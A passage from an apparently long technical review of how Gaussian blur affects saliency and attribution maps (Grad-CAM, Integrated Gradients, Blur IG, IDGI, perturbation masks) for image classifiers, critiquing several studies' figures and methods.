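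On ImageNette, retraining raised the network's correlation with the clean maps up to six times as much as fine-tuning did, and its classification performance up to 2.3 times as much. On the wearable-camera pictures, the retrained network's correlation was up to 229% higher than the regular network's. Task performance and agreement with the clean maps rose together, which suggests that the blurred photographs still contained usable evidence in the regions those maps mark.

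The new network's map is weaker evidence that the network relies on the marked regions. It is a genuine Grad-CAM map, computed from the network's own features and derivatives, but training has pushed it towards a chosen pattern. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use the technique to make an unfair model look fair. Settling whether the network relies on those regions would require altering them in the blurred photograph and checking whether the score drops.

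### What people made of the maps

Zhang and colleagues ran two user studies with ten ImageNette photographs, either sharp or blurred at σ = 16 or σ = 32. In one, 32 people looked at each sharp photograph and selected the cells of a 5 × 5 grid that mattered most for its label. The researchers correlated these selections with clean maps, the regular network's maps for blurred inputs, and the retrained network's maps.

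| | Agreement with people's selections, as a share of the clean maps' | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean map | 100% | 7.8 |
| Blurred-input map, regular network | 21–44% | 3.1–5.0 |
| Blurred-input map, retrained network | 69–79% | 6.0–7.2 |

The ranges cover the two blur widths. These figures probably overstate the effect on a typical photograph, because the researchers chose pictures whose clean maps marked the right object and whose maps at σ = 32 visibly marked something irrelevant. They did this so that participants would have a difference to notice. They acknowledge that the regular network's maps for these pictures correlated slightly less with the clean maps than average.

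In the other study, 155 people used a map to try to recognise the photographs before they saw the sharp version. At σ = 16 they chose the wrong label in 18.2% of trials with the regular network's map and in 9.5% with the retrained network's map. This apparent benefit is large but statistically fragile. If the quoted margins are standard errors, as in the first study, the difference is a little under two standard errors. The overall effect of map type on correct labelling had a p-value of 0.043, which missed the threshold of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues had set. At σ = 32 map type made no difference to labelling.

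People's ratings of the maps differed much more clearly. At σ = 16, they rated the helpfulness of the retrained network's maps at 1.56 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.15 for the regular network's. But a map that people find helpful may still be wrong. One participant thought a misleading map made a blurry picture clearer, and discovered only from the sharp version that the map pointed to the wrong spot.

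Both studies show that blur moves Grad-CAM maps away from what people consider important. Neither tested whether the network relied on the regions its maps highlighted in blurred images.

### Grad-CAM against a method without gradients

*Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot, 2022) compared Grad-CAM with the Bordeaux group's own Feature Explanation Method (FEM), which computes no gradients. FEM marks the positions where a feature map in the last convolutional layer is far above that map's average. It then adds up the marks, giving more weight to feature maps with a higher average. The calculation doesn't use a class, so FEM can't separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog", and a change of predicted class has no direct effect on its map.

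A variant, MLFEM, applies FEM to all 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 and merges the results with a small network. Because this network was trained on records of where people look, MLFEM has an advantage in any comparison with human gaze.

Zhukov and colleagues made 40 blurred copies of each of 50 photographs that their ResNet-50 classified correctly, 2,000 in all. They combined ten blur widths, from σ = 1.25 to σ = 6, with four sizes of mask, the square of pixels over which the blur averages. The largest mask, 11 × 11 pixels, reached only five pixels to each side, so it cut off the σ = 6 blur at less than one standard deviation. At σ = 6, the remaining weights have a standard deviation of about 3.0 pixels in the largest mask and 1.4 in the smallest, 5 × 5. The actual range of blur was therefore much narrower than the nominal range.

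The researchers computed the Lipschitz ratio between the maps for clean and blurred inputs, and measured how well each map agreed with human attention. The attention data came from SALICON, a dataset in which people moved a mouse to bring parts of a photograph into focus, as a cheap substitute for eye tracking. People explored the photographs freely and did not have to classify them.

The paper tabulates how much each average changes from one blur width to the next. The table here averages those nine changes, separately for blurred images that kept their original label and for those that did not.

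| Average change per blur step | FEM | MLFEM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio, label kept | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Lipschitz ratio, label changed | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Correlation with gaze, label kept | 1.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Correlation with gaze, label changed | 1.5% | 4.6% | 7.9% |

The three methods have nearly equal average Lipschitz ratios when the label is kept, so these averages don't support Zhukov and colleagues' conclusion that FEM is the most stable method under blur. FEM does have a clear advantage in agreement with gaze, especially for images whose label changed. Its independence from the class should help it most on those images, so its stability may partly result from leaving out class information.

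The percentages are averages over many images, so they can stay level while individual maps change in different directions. They also start at σ = 1.25, so they leave out the change from the sharp photograph to the first blurred copy, which could be the largest change.

Results for noise from the same paper suggest that this omission matters. Doubling the noise from its lowest level roughly doubles the image's distance from the original. If the maps' distance from the clean map stayed the same, the Lipschitz ratio would fall by 50%, then by 33% and 25% at the next two levels. For FEM, it changed by 40%, 29% and 23%. If those changes were all falls, quadrupling the noise increased the distance from the clean map by only about 30%, and most of the disturbance was already present at the lowest level. Blur may cause a similar early jump that the reported results don't show.

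Zhukov and colleagues also propose the Lipschitz ratio as a substitute for gaze data, because the two correlate. On blurred images that kept their label, the correlation was 0.66 for FEM and 0.48 for Grad-CAM. A larger ratio means a map that changes more, so these positive correlations, taken literally, mean that less stable maps agreed better with human attention. The ratio and the agreement with gaze data may both fall as blur increases, in which case the correlation shows little about the quality of either method.

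### Whether a changed map is an error

Zhang and colleagues treat the clean image's map as the standard and call the blurred image's map deviated. Zhukov and colleagues instead expect a good method's map to change under blur, because the feature maps change. In their example, a filter detects a contour, but a strong blur smooths the contour away and the image has to be classified without it.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues accept that the regular network's maps reflect its reasoning. They object that the maps conflict with what users expect, and they propose changing the network. The dispute is about what a map is for. A map that marks the fish helps someone find it in a blurred picture, but someone deciding whether to trust the label "fish" needs to know that the network was relying on the man. Requiring the map to match the one for the clean image,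 without changing the network, would hide that reliance.

One way to separate the two cases is to compare maps only when the model's prediction hasn't changed. FASS keeps a pair of images only if the top-ranked class is the same for both. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) similarly defines stability over nearby images with the same prediction. This excludes pairs like the one whose predicted class changed from fish to dog, where the two maps may explain different classes.

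A network can still rely on different evidence in two images it labels the same, such as a cat's whiskers in one and its outline in the other. It can also keep its first choice while losing most of its confidence, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar list as a limitation of their filter. Blur also creates a selection problem, because as its width increases, the images that keep their label are increasingly those it affects least. The average stability of the remaining pairs could therefore hold steady, or even improve, while the maps for most photographs get worse.

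In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter condition, counting two images as similar only if their pixels are close and their raw scores for the predicted class differ by no more than a limit δ. For each picture, they train a small generative network to produce variants that meet this condition, then average the distance between the attribution maps.

Kiourti and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one poorly trained classifier for each. An existing sensitivity measure ranked attribution methods differently for the two classifiers. For example, it put IG last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the poorly trained one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both, which they take as a sign that it measures the method rather than the network. That is a reasonable goal, but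 a consistent ranking isn't necessarily correct. Their limit, δ, is also loose. It is 5 in the examples they show, and a change of that size in the predicted class's score would alter the odds of that class by a factor of about 150 if the rival scores stayed fixed.

A changed map can be correct even when the score stays exactly the same. In the worked row without a threshold, blur changed the gradient but not the score, and the new map was correct. A rule that compares only outputs would count that map as unstable.

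*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) instead measures the change in the explanation relative to the change in the model's behaviour, which can include its internal representations. This suits blur better, because a large change in the map is less suspicious when the features have also changed a lot. But the measure can be too lenient. A map that barely responds to the network would score very well whenever the features change substantially, and a large internal change could give almost any map a good score.

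None of these conditions can replace a separate test of faithfulness. Kiourti and colleagues also measured whether the total attribution of random sets of pixels matched the drop in score when they overwrote those pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by their measure but did worst on this test. IG and gradient × input were less stable but did better. The test is imperfect because overwriting pixels creates unfamiliar images, but the results suggest that choosing a more stable map can mean choosing a less faithful one.

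### Retrained networks as a control

A correlation of 0.6 between a clean map and a blurred-input map is hard to judge without a baseline. A natural one is how much the map for a sharp image changes when the network is retrained. Ye (2024) reports in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that gradient-based maps are often highly sensitive to the training data and to randomness during training. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can therefore give different maps for the same sharp photograph.

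Suppose someone trains a network twice with different random starting weights, and the two networks' maps for unblurred photographs correlate at 0.6. If the maps from before and after blurring also correlate at 0.6, the blur disturbs the maps about as much as retraining does. If the two networks' maps correlate at 0.95 instead, the same blur disturbs the maps much more than retraining does. Both comparisons should use the same class and the same photographs.

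This control matters especially for the fine-tuned networks in the Debiased-CAM study. Their blurred-input maps had to match the clean maps of the regular network, which has different weights, rather than their own clean maps. Some of the difference could therefore come from fine-tuning rather than the blur. This possibility deserves attention because, in the colour experiment, fine-tuning on colour-shifted pictures left performance about the same but lowered the correlation with the regular network's clean maps. Zhang and colleagues interpret the lower correlation as a loss of explanation quality, but it might also be ordinary variation between networks.

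Comparing a fine-tuned network's maps for blurred and clean inputs would separate the effect of blur from the effect of fine-tuning. Vasiljevic and colleagues compared the gates in VGG-16 this way and found that, after extra training on blurred images, the late-layer gates for the blurred and clean versions of their example photograph nearly matched. A fine-tuned network's Grad-CAM map might therefore be fairly stable under blur even if it differs from the regular network's map.

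### Benchmarks without blur, and the missing pixel gradients

Larger tests of stability mostly use alterations other than blur. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar find that Quantus, LATEC and OpenXAI, three collections of tests for attribution methods, measure stability mainly by adding small amounts of noise. Their own test, FASS, applies rotation, sideways shifts, brightening, noise and JPEG compression to about 70,000 images, but no blur. Kiourti and colleagues don't test blur either.

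FASS still gives some idea of how maps at different scales compare. These are its averages for ImageNet, over four networks and all five alterations:

| | Structural similarity | Rank score | Equivalent rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

FASS computes its rank score by adding 1 to the correlation and halving the result, so unrelated maps get 0.5. The published totals add up only if the printed rank figures are on this scale, so IG's 0.60 corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.21. IG's structural similarity is fairly high given its top-100 overlap of 6%, perhaps because most of an IG map is nearly flat after rescaling.

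Grad-CAM's lead also deserves somewhat less weight because, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest, its 7 × 7 grid absorbs small disturbances, much as averaging in pairs did for the row of pixels. Rotation and shifts put fine maps at a further disadvantage. A faithful map of a rotated cat should be rotated too, so comparing it position by position with the original counts a correct change as instability. Blur avoids this problem because it leaves objects where they are.

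Some of the paper's numbers conflict. It reports an average Grad-CAM total of 0.722 on ImageNet, but the lowest total it gives for any of the four networks is 0.790. Its two tables of how many image pairs kept their predicted class are also inconsistent. The highest rates for each alteration average 40.8% in one table, but the other gives ImageNet an average of 63.3% across the same alterations. The order of the methods may well hold, but the exact values and the retention rates are unreliable.

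Zhang and colleagues expect strong blur to degrade IG more severely than Grad-CAM, because IG produces fine maps that resemble edge detection. The calculations for the pixel row and the gap in FASS both make this plausible, but it is still a prediction, because none of the studies discussed here compares input gradients, IG or SmoothGrad between sharp photographs and their blurred copies. Such a comparison would need to fix the class and differentiate its raw score. It should also report the pixel maps both at full resolution and averaged down to Grad-CAM's grid, to show how much of any difference between the methods comes from scale alone.

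## Blurred baselines and blur paths in Integrated Gradients

Blur can also enter an attribution map through the baseline of Integrated Gradients (IG), while the photograph being explained stays sharp. With the blurred copy Bx as the baseline, the attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − (Bx)ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight path from Bx to x)

The factor x − Bx is the detail that the blur removed. On the row of pixels that steps from 0 to 1 between pixels 4 and 5, a blur with σ = 1 makes this factor −0.06, −0.30, +0.30 and +0.06 at pixels 3 to 6, and nearly zero elsewhere. Flat regions therefore get no attribution, regardless of the model.

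Suppose a classifier scores an image by its average brightness, so every pixel matters equally. With a black baseline, every bright pixel gets the same attribution. With the blurred baseline, the map shows only the edge, although the classifier doesn't detect edges.

A wider blur extends the credit further inside an object. For the central pixel of a uniform disc with radius R, a fraction exp(−R²/2σ²) of the blur weight falls outside the disc. If the disc is 120 pixels across, the centre differs from its blurred value by 1% of the disc's contrast with the background when σ = 20 pixels, and by 32% when σ = 40. At the rim, the difference is about half the contrast. As σ grows further, the baseline approaches a uniform image in the photograph's average colour, so pixels of that colour get no credit.

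### Black, blurred and noise baselines

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several baselines on Inception V4, a convolutional network from 2016. A black baseline hides black objects because black pixels get no attribution. A blurred baseline emphasises high-frequency detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours also resembles their average and so changes little when blurred. Uniform noise, with every value drawn at random from the full range, avoids a bias towards any colour or texture. But some of its pixels match the photograph by chance and get no attribution, so the map has to be averaged over many random baselines.

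The article also reports a test on 1,000 correctly classified images, which removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the raw score fell. Baselines of uniform noise or training photographs did better than most. The blurred baseline equalled them when the test removed pixels by blurring them, with σ = 20 for both the baseline and the removal. Some of that success comes from using the same blur for both, because blurring a pixel changes the image only where x and Bx differ, and a blurred baseline can rank only those pixels highly. The article doesn't name a best baseline.

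Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, tested a baseline filled with the photograph's average pixel value, which is close to what a very wide blur produces. They scored each map by how much the model's output rose when they restored the highest-ranked pixels first, minus how much output remained when they deleted those pixels first. On ResNet-50 and 2,500 ImageNet photographs, the average-value baseline scored 0.47, black 0.37 and Gaussian noise 0.30. The order was the same on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16.

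Akhtar and Jalwana's own method starts from a blurred copy and adjusts it until the network's raw scores nearly match those for the photograph. It also forces every pixel to differ from the original by a minimum amount, so that no pixel automatically gets zero credit. The method raised the result on ResNet-50 to 0.53. With a black baseline instead, the rest of the method reached 0.38, so most of the gain came from the new baseline. They give no result for a plain blurred baseline, so it is unclear how much the forced difference contributes.

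In ordinary IG, matching the baseline's score to the photograph's would also make the attributions sum to about zero, because of completeness, so the map would no longer explain the photograph's score.

### A path of ever sharper images

On the straight path from Bx to x, every intermediate image is a mixture of the sharp photograph and its blurred copy, so fine detail is faintly present from the start. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) changed the path as well as the baseline in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. Their Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG) starts from a very blurred copy and reduces the blur width until the photograph is sharp, so large shapes appear first and fine texture last.

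They measure the blur by a parameter α, with weights proportional to exp(−(m² + n²)/α) for a neighbour m pixels across and n down. Comparison with the usual Gaussian formula shows that α = 2σ². If x(α) is the photograph blurred by that amount and g is the input gradient, the attribution of pixel i is

BlurIGᵢ(x) = −∫₀^∞ gᵢ(x(α)) × dxᵢ(α)/dα dα

At each blur width, the method multiplies the derivative for pixel i by the rate at which that pixel changes. The minus sign appears because the path runs from large α down to zero.

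To compute it, a program chooses a largest value α_max and a number of steps s, and replaces the integral with a sum:

BlurIGᵢ(x) ≈ −(α_max/s) Σ gᵢ(x(αⱼ)) × dxᵢ(αⱼ)/dα, with αⱼ = j·α_max/s for j = 1 to s

The published version of this sum omits the minus sign. Each step requires one blurred image, one backward pass, and a numerical estimate of how fast the pixels change.

Xu and colleagues advise making α_max large enough that the most blurred image carries no information. They give no universal value, because a faint feature disappears at a smaller blur width than a strong one. The most blurred image still acts as a baseline, although they present the method as removing the need for one. By completeness, the attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the most blurred image's score.

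Equal steps in α are wasteful. If the largest blur width is σ = 50, then α_max is 5,000, and with 100 steps the last image before the sharp one still has σ = 5. The last step would then add nearly all detail that repeats every 8 pixels or less.

In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the resulting error on Inception v3. They compared the sum of the attributions with the difference in score that it should equal. Blur IG was off by 89% with 16 steps and by 11% with 128, while IG was off by 71% and 7% with the same numbers of steps. They used 200 photographs to find where the method's integrand changes fastest, and concentrated the steps there. This cut Blur IG's error to 27% with 16 steps and 4% with 128. Errors in individual pixels can be larger, because positive and negative errors partly cancel in the sum.

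### Why the Laplacian appears

A wave with frequency ω keeps a fraction exp(−σ²ω²/2) of its height after a Gaussian blur. Because α = 2σ², this fraction equals exp(−αω²/4). The rate of change in the integral is the derivative with respect to α, which equals the blurred wave multiplied by −ω²/4.

The Laplacian ∇² adds the second derivative across the image to the second derivative down it. Applied to the same wave, it multiplies it by −ω². So the rate of change is a quarter of the Laplacian for every wave, and therefore for any image, since an image is a sum of waves:

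dx(α)/dα = ¼ ∇²x(α)

This is the heat equation, which also describes how warmth spreads through a metal plate. The constant depends on the choice of parameter, and would be ½ if the formula used σ² instead of α. Substituting into the integral gives

BlurIGᵢ(x) = −¼ ∫₀^∞ gᵢ(x(α)) × ∇²xᵢ(α) dα

The Laplacian is negative where a spot is brighter than its surroundings and positive where it is darker. It has opposite signs on the two sides of an edge. It is zero in a region that stays flat at every blur width on the path, so Blur IG assigns no attribution there either.

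For pixel i, these weights add up to its sharp value minus its most blurred value, which is the factor x − Bx again. Blur IG divides this difference into slices, one for each blur width, and multiplies each slice by the gradient at that width. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every blur width, so Blur IG gives the same map as ordinary IG with the most blurred image as its baseline.

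The methods differ when gates flip along the path. The table uses the edge detector that ignores rises smaller than 0.15. A blur with σ = 3 reduces this detector's score to zero, so σ = 3 can be the starting point.

| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.850 | 0 |
| IG, baseline blurred at σ = 3 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Blur IG, starting at σ = 3 | 0.267 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.267 |

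All three rows add up to the score, 0.85. With a blurred baseline, the dark side of the edge gets as much credit as the bright side. Blur IG also credits pixels 3 and 6, so its map of a sharp edge is wider than the edge. This happens because the edge is a ramp for most of the blur path, and the neighbouring gates open on a ramp.

### Locating evidence by scale

At blur width σ, the Laplacian weights a wave of angular frequency ω in proportion to ω² exp(−σ²ω²/2). The factor ω² makes the weight small for slow waves, and the exponential makes it small for fast ones. The weight is largest at ω = √2/σ, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats about every 4.4σ pixels, so each part of the path concentrates on one range of sizes. Stopping the sum at different blur widths gives a series of maps that show where the evidence is at each scale.

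For the edge detector, the score rises by 0.10 as σ falls from 3 to 2, by 0.33 from 2 to 1, and by 0.42 from 1 to 0. So about half the evidence is in detail finer than σ = 1.

Xu and colleagues applied this to Inception-ResNet-v2, which normally takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. For "steel arch bridge", most of the attribution accumulated between σ = 6 and σ = 3. For "Maltese dog", most of it accumulated between σ = 3 and σ = 0, probably because dog breeds differ in fine detail. The dogs and bridges filled similar parts of their photographs, so object size alone doesn't explain the difference.

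### Whether the path adds new features

A path that adds features the photograph doesn't contain can produce attributions for them. Xu and colleagues therefore borrow a requirement from scale-space theory, the study of images at many blur widths. As blur increases, no local maximum of brightness may rise and no local minimum may fall. The heat equation guarantees this, because the Laplacian at a maximum is never positive. The Gaussian is the only blur that meets this requirement, is symmetric and continuous in α, and makes two blurs in succession equal one wider blur.

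Fading a photograph to black deepens its existing minima but creates no new maxima or minima. Mixing it with noise creates new maxima and minima. In one example, IG with a noise baseline marked spots outside a starfish, and Xu and colleagues attribute these spots to the noise.

This guarantee is limited even for the image. In two dimensions, a Gaussian blur can create a separate peak by wearing away a narrow ridge that joined a low hill to a higher one. The requirement also doesn't cover what the network recognises, so a blurred image can provide evidence for a different class even if it has no new maxima. For each of 5,000 photographs in 100 classes, Xu and colleagues recorded the last wrong label on the path before the correct one. For lemons, the most frequent was "ping-pong ball" on the blur path and "jackfruit" on IG's path.

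Over all classes, the last wrong label on the blur path was slightly closer in meaning to the correct one. The average distance in WordNet, a tree of word meanings, was 8.59 steps, compared with 9.17 for IG from noise. This difference was barely enough to establish that the true gap is larger than a quarter of a step. WordNet distance also doesn't account for appearance, so a jackfruit is closer to a lemon than a ping-pong ball is.

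### Photographs, retinas and sounds

In a photograph of an eggnog carton, Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while IG and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the carton. The network classified similar containers without a label as "water jug", which supports Blur IG's attribution. This check is more informative than the usual comparison with what a person would mark, because it tests the network's behaviour.

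The larger tests compared maps with regions that people had drawn on 9,684 ImageNet photographs, using Inception v1, and on 141 retinal images, using a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. AUC is the chance that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than a random one outside it, and F1 balances missed pixels against falsely marked ones. XRAI, one of the methods in the table, adds up IG scores over segments of the image.

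| | ImageNet AUC | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, random baselines | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.285 |

On ImageNet, Blur IG outperformed ordinary IG but not the coarser methods. Xu and colleagues say it does better on retinal images, but its lead in AUC is only 0.003, and its F1 score is lower than IG's.

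In one retinal image, IG with a noise baseline marked an overexposed bright spot along with real lesions, and Blur IG marked only the lesions. The spot was a camera artefact, but the example doesn't show that Blur IG's map is the better explanation. An overexposed area is flat inside, and Blur IG gives flat areas little credit even if the network relies on them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this kind, describing IG as biased towards colour and Blur IG towards shape.

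The audio experiment used a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. As the blur increased, a network's classification of a violin recording changed to "synthesizer", then "singing bowl", and eventually "silence". Across seven violin recordings, Blur IG located the evidence for "violin" at high pitches and for "music" at low ones. But pitch is a position on the spectrogram, so this result doesn't depend on Blur IG's ability to separate scales.

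### When the photograph is already blurred

When Gaussian blurs are combined, their squared widths add, and so do their values of α. If a photograph has already been blurred with a Gaussian of width σ₀, its blur path is therefore the part of the sharp photograph's path from σ₀ upwards. If both maps use the same class and the same most blurred image, the blurred photograph's map equals the sharp photograph's map minus the attribution accumulated below σ₀. This is exact apart from effects at the image borders and errors from approximating the integral with a sum.

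For example, blurring the pixel row at σ = 1 lowers the attribution of pixels 3 and 6 from 0.267 to 0.210 each, and of pixels 4 and 5 from 0.158 to 0.007 each. The total attribution falls from 0.85 to 0.43, which is the blurred row's score. A blur with σ = 3 should remove most of the attribution for the Maltese dog but leave most of it for the bridge.

The map therefore changes gradually as the photograph becomes more blurred, without the jumps seen in the plain input gradient. This stability comes from the path, so it can't be used to judge how robust the network is. The argument also doesn't hold for motion blur and defocus, which don't lie on a Gaussian path.

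### Comparisons with Guided IG and IDGI

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed Guided IG to reduce the noise that IG accumulates on its straight path. It changes the pixels with the smallest derivatives first. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) compared Guided IG with IG and Blur IG on 11 convolutional networks, using between 33,000 and 39,000 ImageNet photographs for each network.

They also introduced a correction that works on any path. Suppose that one step changes the score by d. Ordinary path methods multiply each pixel's derivative by that pixel's change. Part of the step runs at right angles to the gradient, and its contributions cancel in the total but remain in the map as noise. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) instead gives pixel i the share

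d × gᵢ² / Σ gₖ²

where the sum runs over all pixels. The pixel's own change has vanished from the formula, and on a blur path the Laplacian goes with it. IDGI can therefore give credit to a flat region if the gradient there is large. On the other hand, every pixel in a step gets the sign of d, so a single step can't show evidence for and against the class at once.

The results below are for Inception v3. All three tests restore the top-ranked pixels first and give higher scores to maps that lead the model to the correct answer sooner. The insertion test starts from a black image. The other two start from a heavily blurred copy and plot accuracy against how much of the image has been restored, measured by compressed file size or by structural similarity.

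| | Insertion from black | From blur, file size | From blur, structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.348 | 0.203 | 0.264 |
| Guided IG | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.268 |
| Blur IG | 0.305 | 0.266 | 0.264 |
| IG + IDGI | 0.478 | 0.343 | 0.333 |
| Guided IG + IDGI | 0.460 | 0.338 | 0.333 |
| Blur IG + IDGI | 0.446 | 0.301 | 0.323 |

Without IDGI, Blur IG came last on the insertion test and first on the file-size test for all 11 networks. The tests' starting images alone don't explain this difference, even though IG and Guided IG use a black baseline. The file-size and structural-similarity tests both start from a blurred copy, yet Guided IG came first on the structural-similarity test for every network. Blur IG's lead therefore depends on how the test measures the restored information, and these results don't establish a best path.

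IDGI improved every method on every network in this study. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the experiment on ten networks and mostly found the same improvement. But on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, IDGI slightly lowered Blur IG's insertion score, for example from 0.241 to 0.237 on ResNet50V2. Singhi and Kumari point out that these networks all have shortcuts past blocks of layers, but couldn't show how the shortcuts would cause the drop.

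The two studies disagree more seriously about Blur IG itself. In the reproduction, its insertion score was 0.039 on VGG-16 and 0.256 on VGG-19, networks that differ by only three layers. Yang and colleagues found 0.192 and 0.206. The disagreement seems more likely to come from a difference in software than from a property of the method, so the exceptions to IDGI's benefit are also uncertain.

Singhi and Kumari also explain why IDGI helps Blur IG less than IG when there are many steps. Most of the visible sharpening happens in about the last tenth of the blur path, so d is close to zero for most steps and few of them contribute to the map.

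In a separate test with Inception v3, compressing photographs as JPEGs changed Blur IG's maps less than those of IG or Guided IG. The measure of change was mean squared error, which also shrinks when a method's scores are smaller overall, so this ranking may partly reflect differences in scale.

All these comparisons use convolutional networks from 2014 to 2018. The results may not carry over to vision transformers, which rely on fine detail differently.

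### What a blurred baseline leaves out

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, object that a blurred baseline depends only on the photograph and so lacks information about alternative classes. An explanation often answers a contrastive question, such as why the network chose "Doberman" over another breed. Comparing a photograph of a Doberman with a blurred copy doesn't show which features distinguish Dobermans from that other breed.

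Zhuo and Ge's method, IG², picks a reference photograph from another class and alters the original in small steps so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of the reference. The altered image becomes the baseline, and the steps become the path. On ImageNet photographs with Inception v3, IG² had an AUC of 0.805 against human outlines, compared with 0.536 for IG from black, 0.599 for Guided IG, and 0.666 for IG with photographs of other classes as baselines. Zhuo and Ge don't include Blur IG in these results, so they don't measure how much the missing information worsens its results.

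One possible reply is that a baseline should stand in for missing information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which predates the objection, takes this view and criticises one candidate, the image farthest from the photograph in pixel values, for containing too much information about the original. By that standard, a baseline should not represent a rival class. Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline then shows which details raised the score above the score for the blurred image, while IG² addresses a different question.

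A blur path can also address the contrastive question without a new baseline. Path methods are linear in the score, so the map for the "Doberman" score minus a rival breed's score is the difference between the two breeds' maps. This difference reflects the network's weights for both classes. The resulting map still assigns no attribution to a region that stays flat along the whole path, even if the region's colour distinguishes the breeds.

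IG² also depends on the choice of reference. For photographs that also contained a distracting object, references from closely related classes gave an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for references from unrelated classes. For objects on a plain background, unrelated classes gave the higher AUC, 0.781 compared with 0.755. Zhuo and Ge reduce this effect by averaging over several references, but averaging also mixes the contrasts with different classes into one map.

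## Blur as a way of removing evidence from an image

Researchers blur parts of an image and measure the change in the class score, both to make attribution maps and to test maps made by other methods. Both uses depend on how much evidence the blur removes and how the classifier responds to a partly blurred image.

### Learning which region to blur

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest region whose deletion makes the score collapse. Each pixel gets a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. In the form that later studies use, the altered image mixes the photograph with its blurred copy:

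Φ(x, m)ᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)(Bx)ᵢ

Fong and Vedaldi's own formula instead varies the blur width from pixel to pixel, up to σ = 10. As printed, it applies the widest blur where m is 1, which must be a slip, because their objective requires the opposite. That objective is to minimise

λ Σ(1 − mᵢ) + f(Φ(x, m))

The first term measures the deleted area, the second is the class probability after the deletion, and λ balances the two.

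The search uses gradients, so it is related to the pixel maps of earlier sections. On an untouched photograph, where every mᵢ is 1, the derivative of the class probability with respect to mᵢ is

gᵢ(x) × (xᵢ − (Bx)ᵢ)

which is the input gradient times the detail that the blur would remove. With a black fill it would be gradient × input. But the search recomputes the gradient as the mask changes, 300 times in their experiments, so it can take account of gates that flip along the way.

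The simple objective often finds masks that fool the network without deleting the object. In one example with a constant-colour fill, the mask drew sharp shapes in the sky and left the pole standing. Fong and Vedaldi report that constant colours and noise cause such artefacts more easily than blur, because they allow sharp contrasts. Their full objective therefore averages the probability over shifts of a few pixels, and adds a penalty for rough masks:

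λ₂ Σ‖∇mᵢ‖³

Here ∇m stands for the differences between neighbouring mask values. A jump from 0 to 1 between two pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread evenly over ten steps adds 10 × 0.1³, or 0.01. The mask also has only 28 × 28 values, and the program enlarges and softens it, so each value affects an area of at least 8 × 8 pixels. These restrictions would make the map smooth for any network.

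Anyone can check the results of this approach by editing the picture. For a photograph of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered it sharply. The masks also didn't depend entirely on blur. On 5,000 photographs, filling the regions chosen by simplified masks with a constant value or noise also lowered the class probability quickly.

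### Wider blur and more scattered masks

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested how these masks depend on the blur radius by comparing the default radius of 10 with 5 and 30 on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. As the radius grew, the masks became noisier and more scattered for an ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more concentrated for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks.

The study doesn't explain this difference. One possibility is that a very wide blur turns the fill into an almost uniform colour. The mask can then create sharp contrasts again, and the search finds the kind of artefact that Fong and Vedaldi saw with constant fills. Such artefacts would have less effect on a network trained to ignore small pixel changes. This explanation would fit both results, but the experiments didn't test it.

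The search is also unstable for reasons unrelated to blur. When Bansal and colleagues changed only the random starting mask, the structural similarity between the resulting maps averaged 0.72 for the ordinary network and 0.95 for the robust one. For one photograph of a couch, the ordinary network's mask looked stable at step 209, noisy at 289, stable at 379 and noisy again at 449. Some of the scatter at radius 30 may therefore be due to when the search stopped.

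### Deletion and insertion tests

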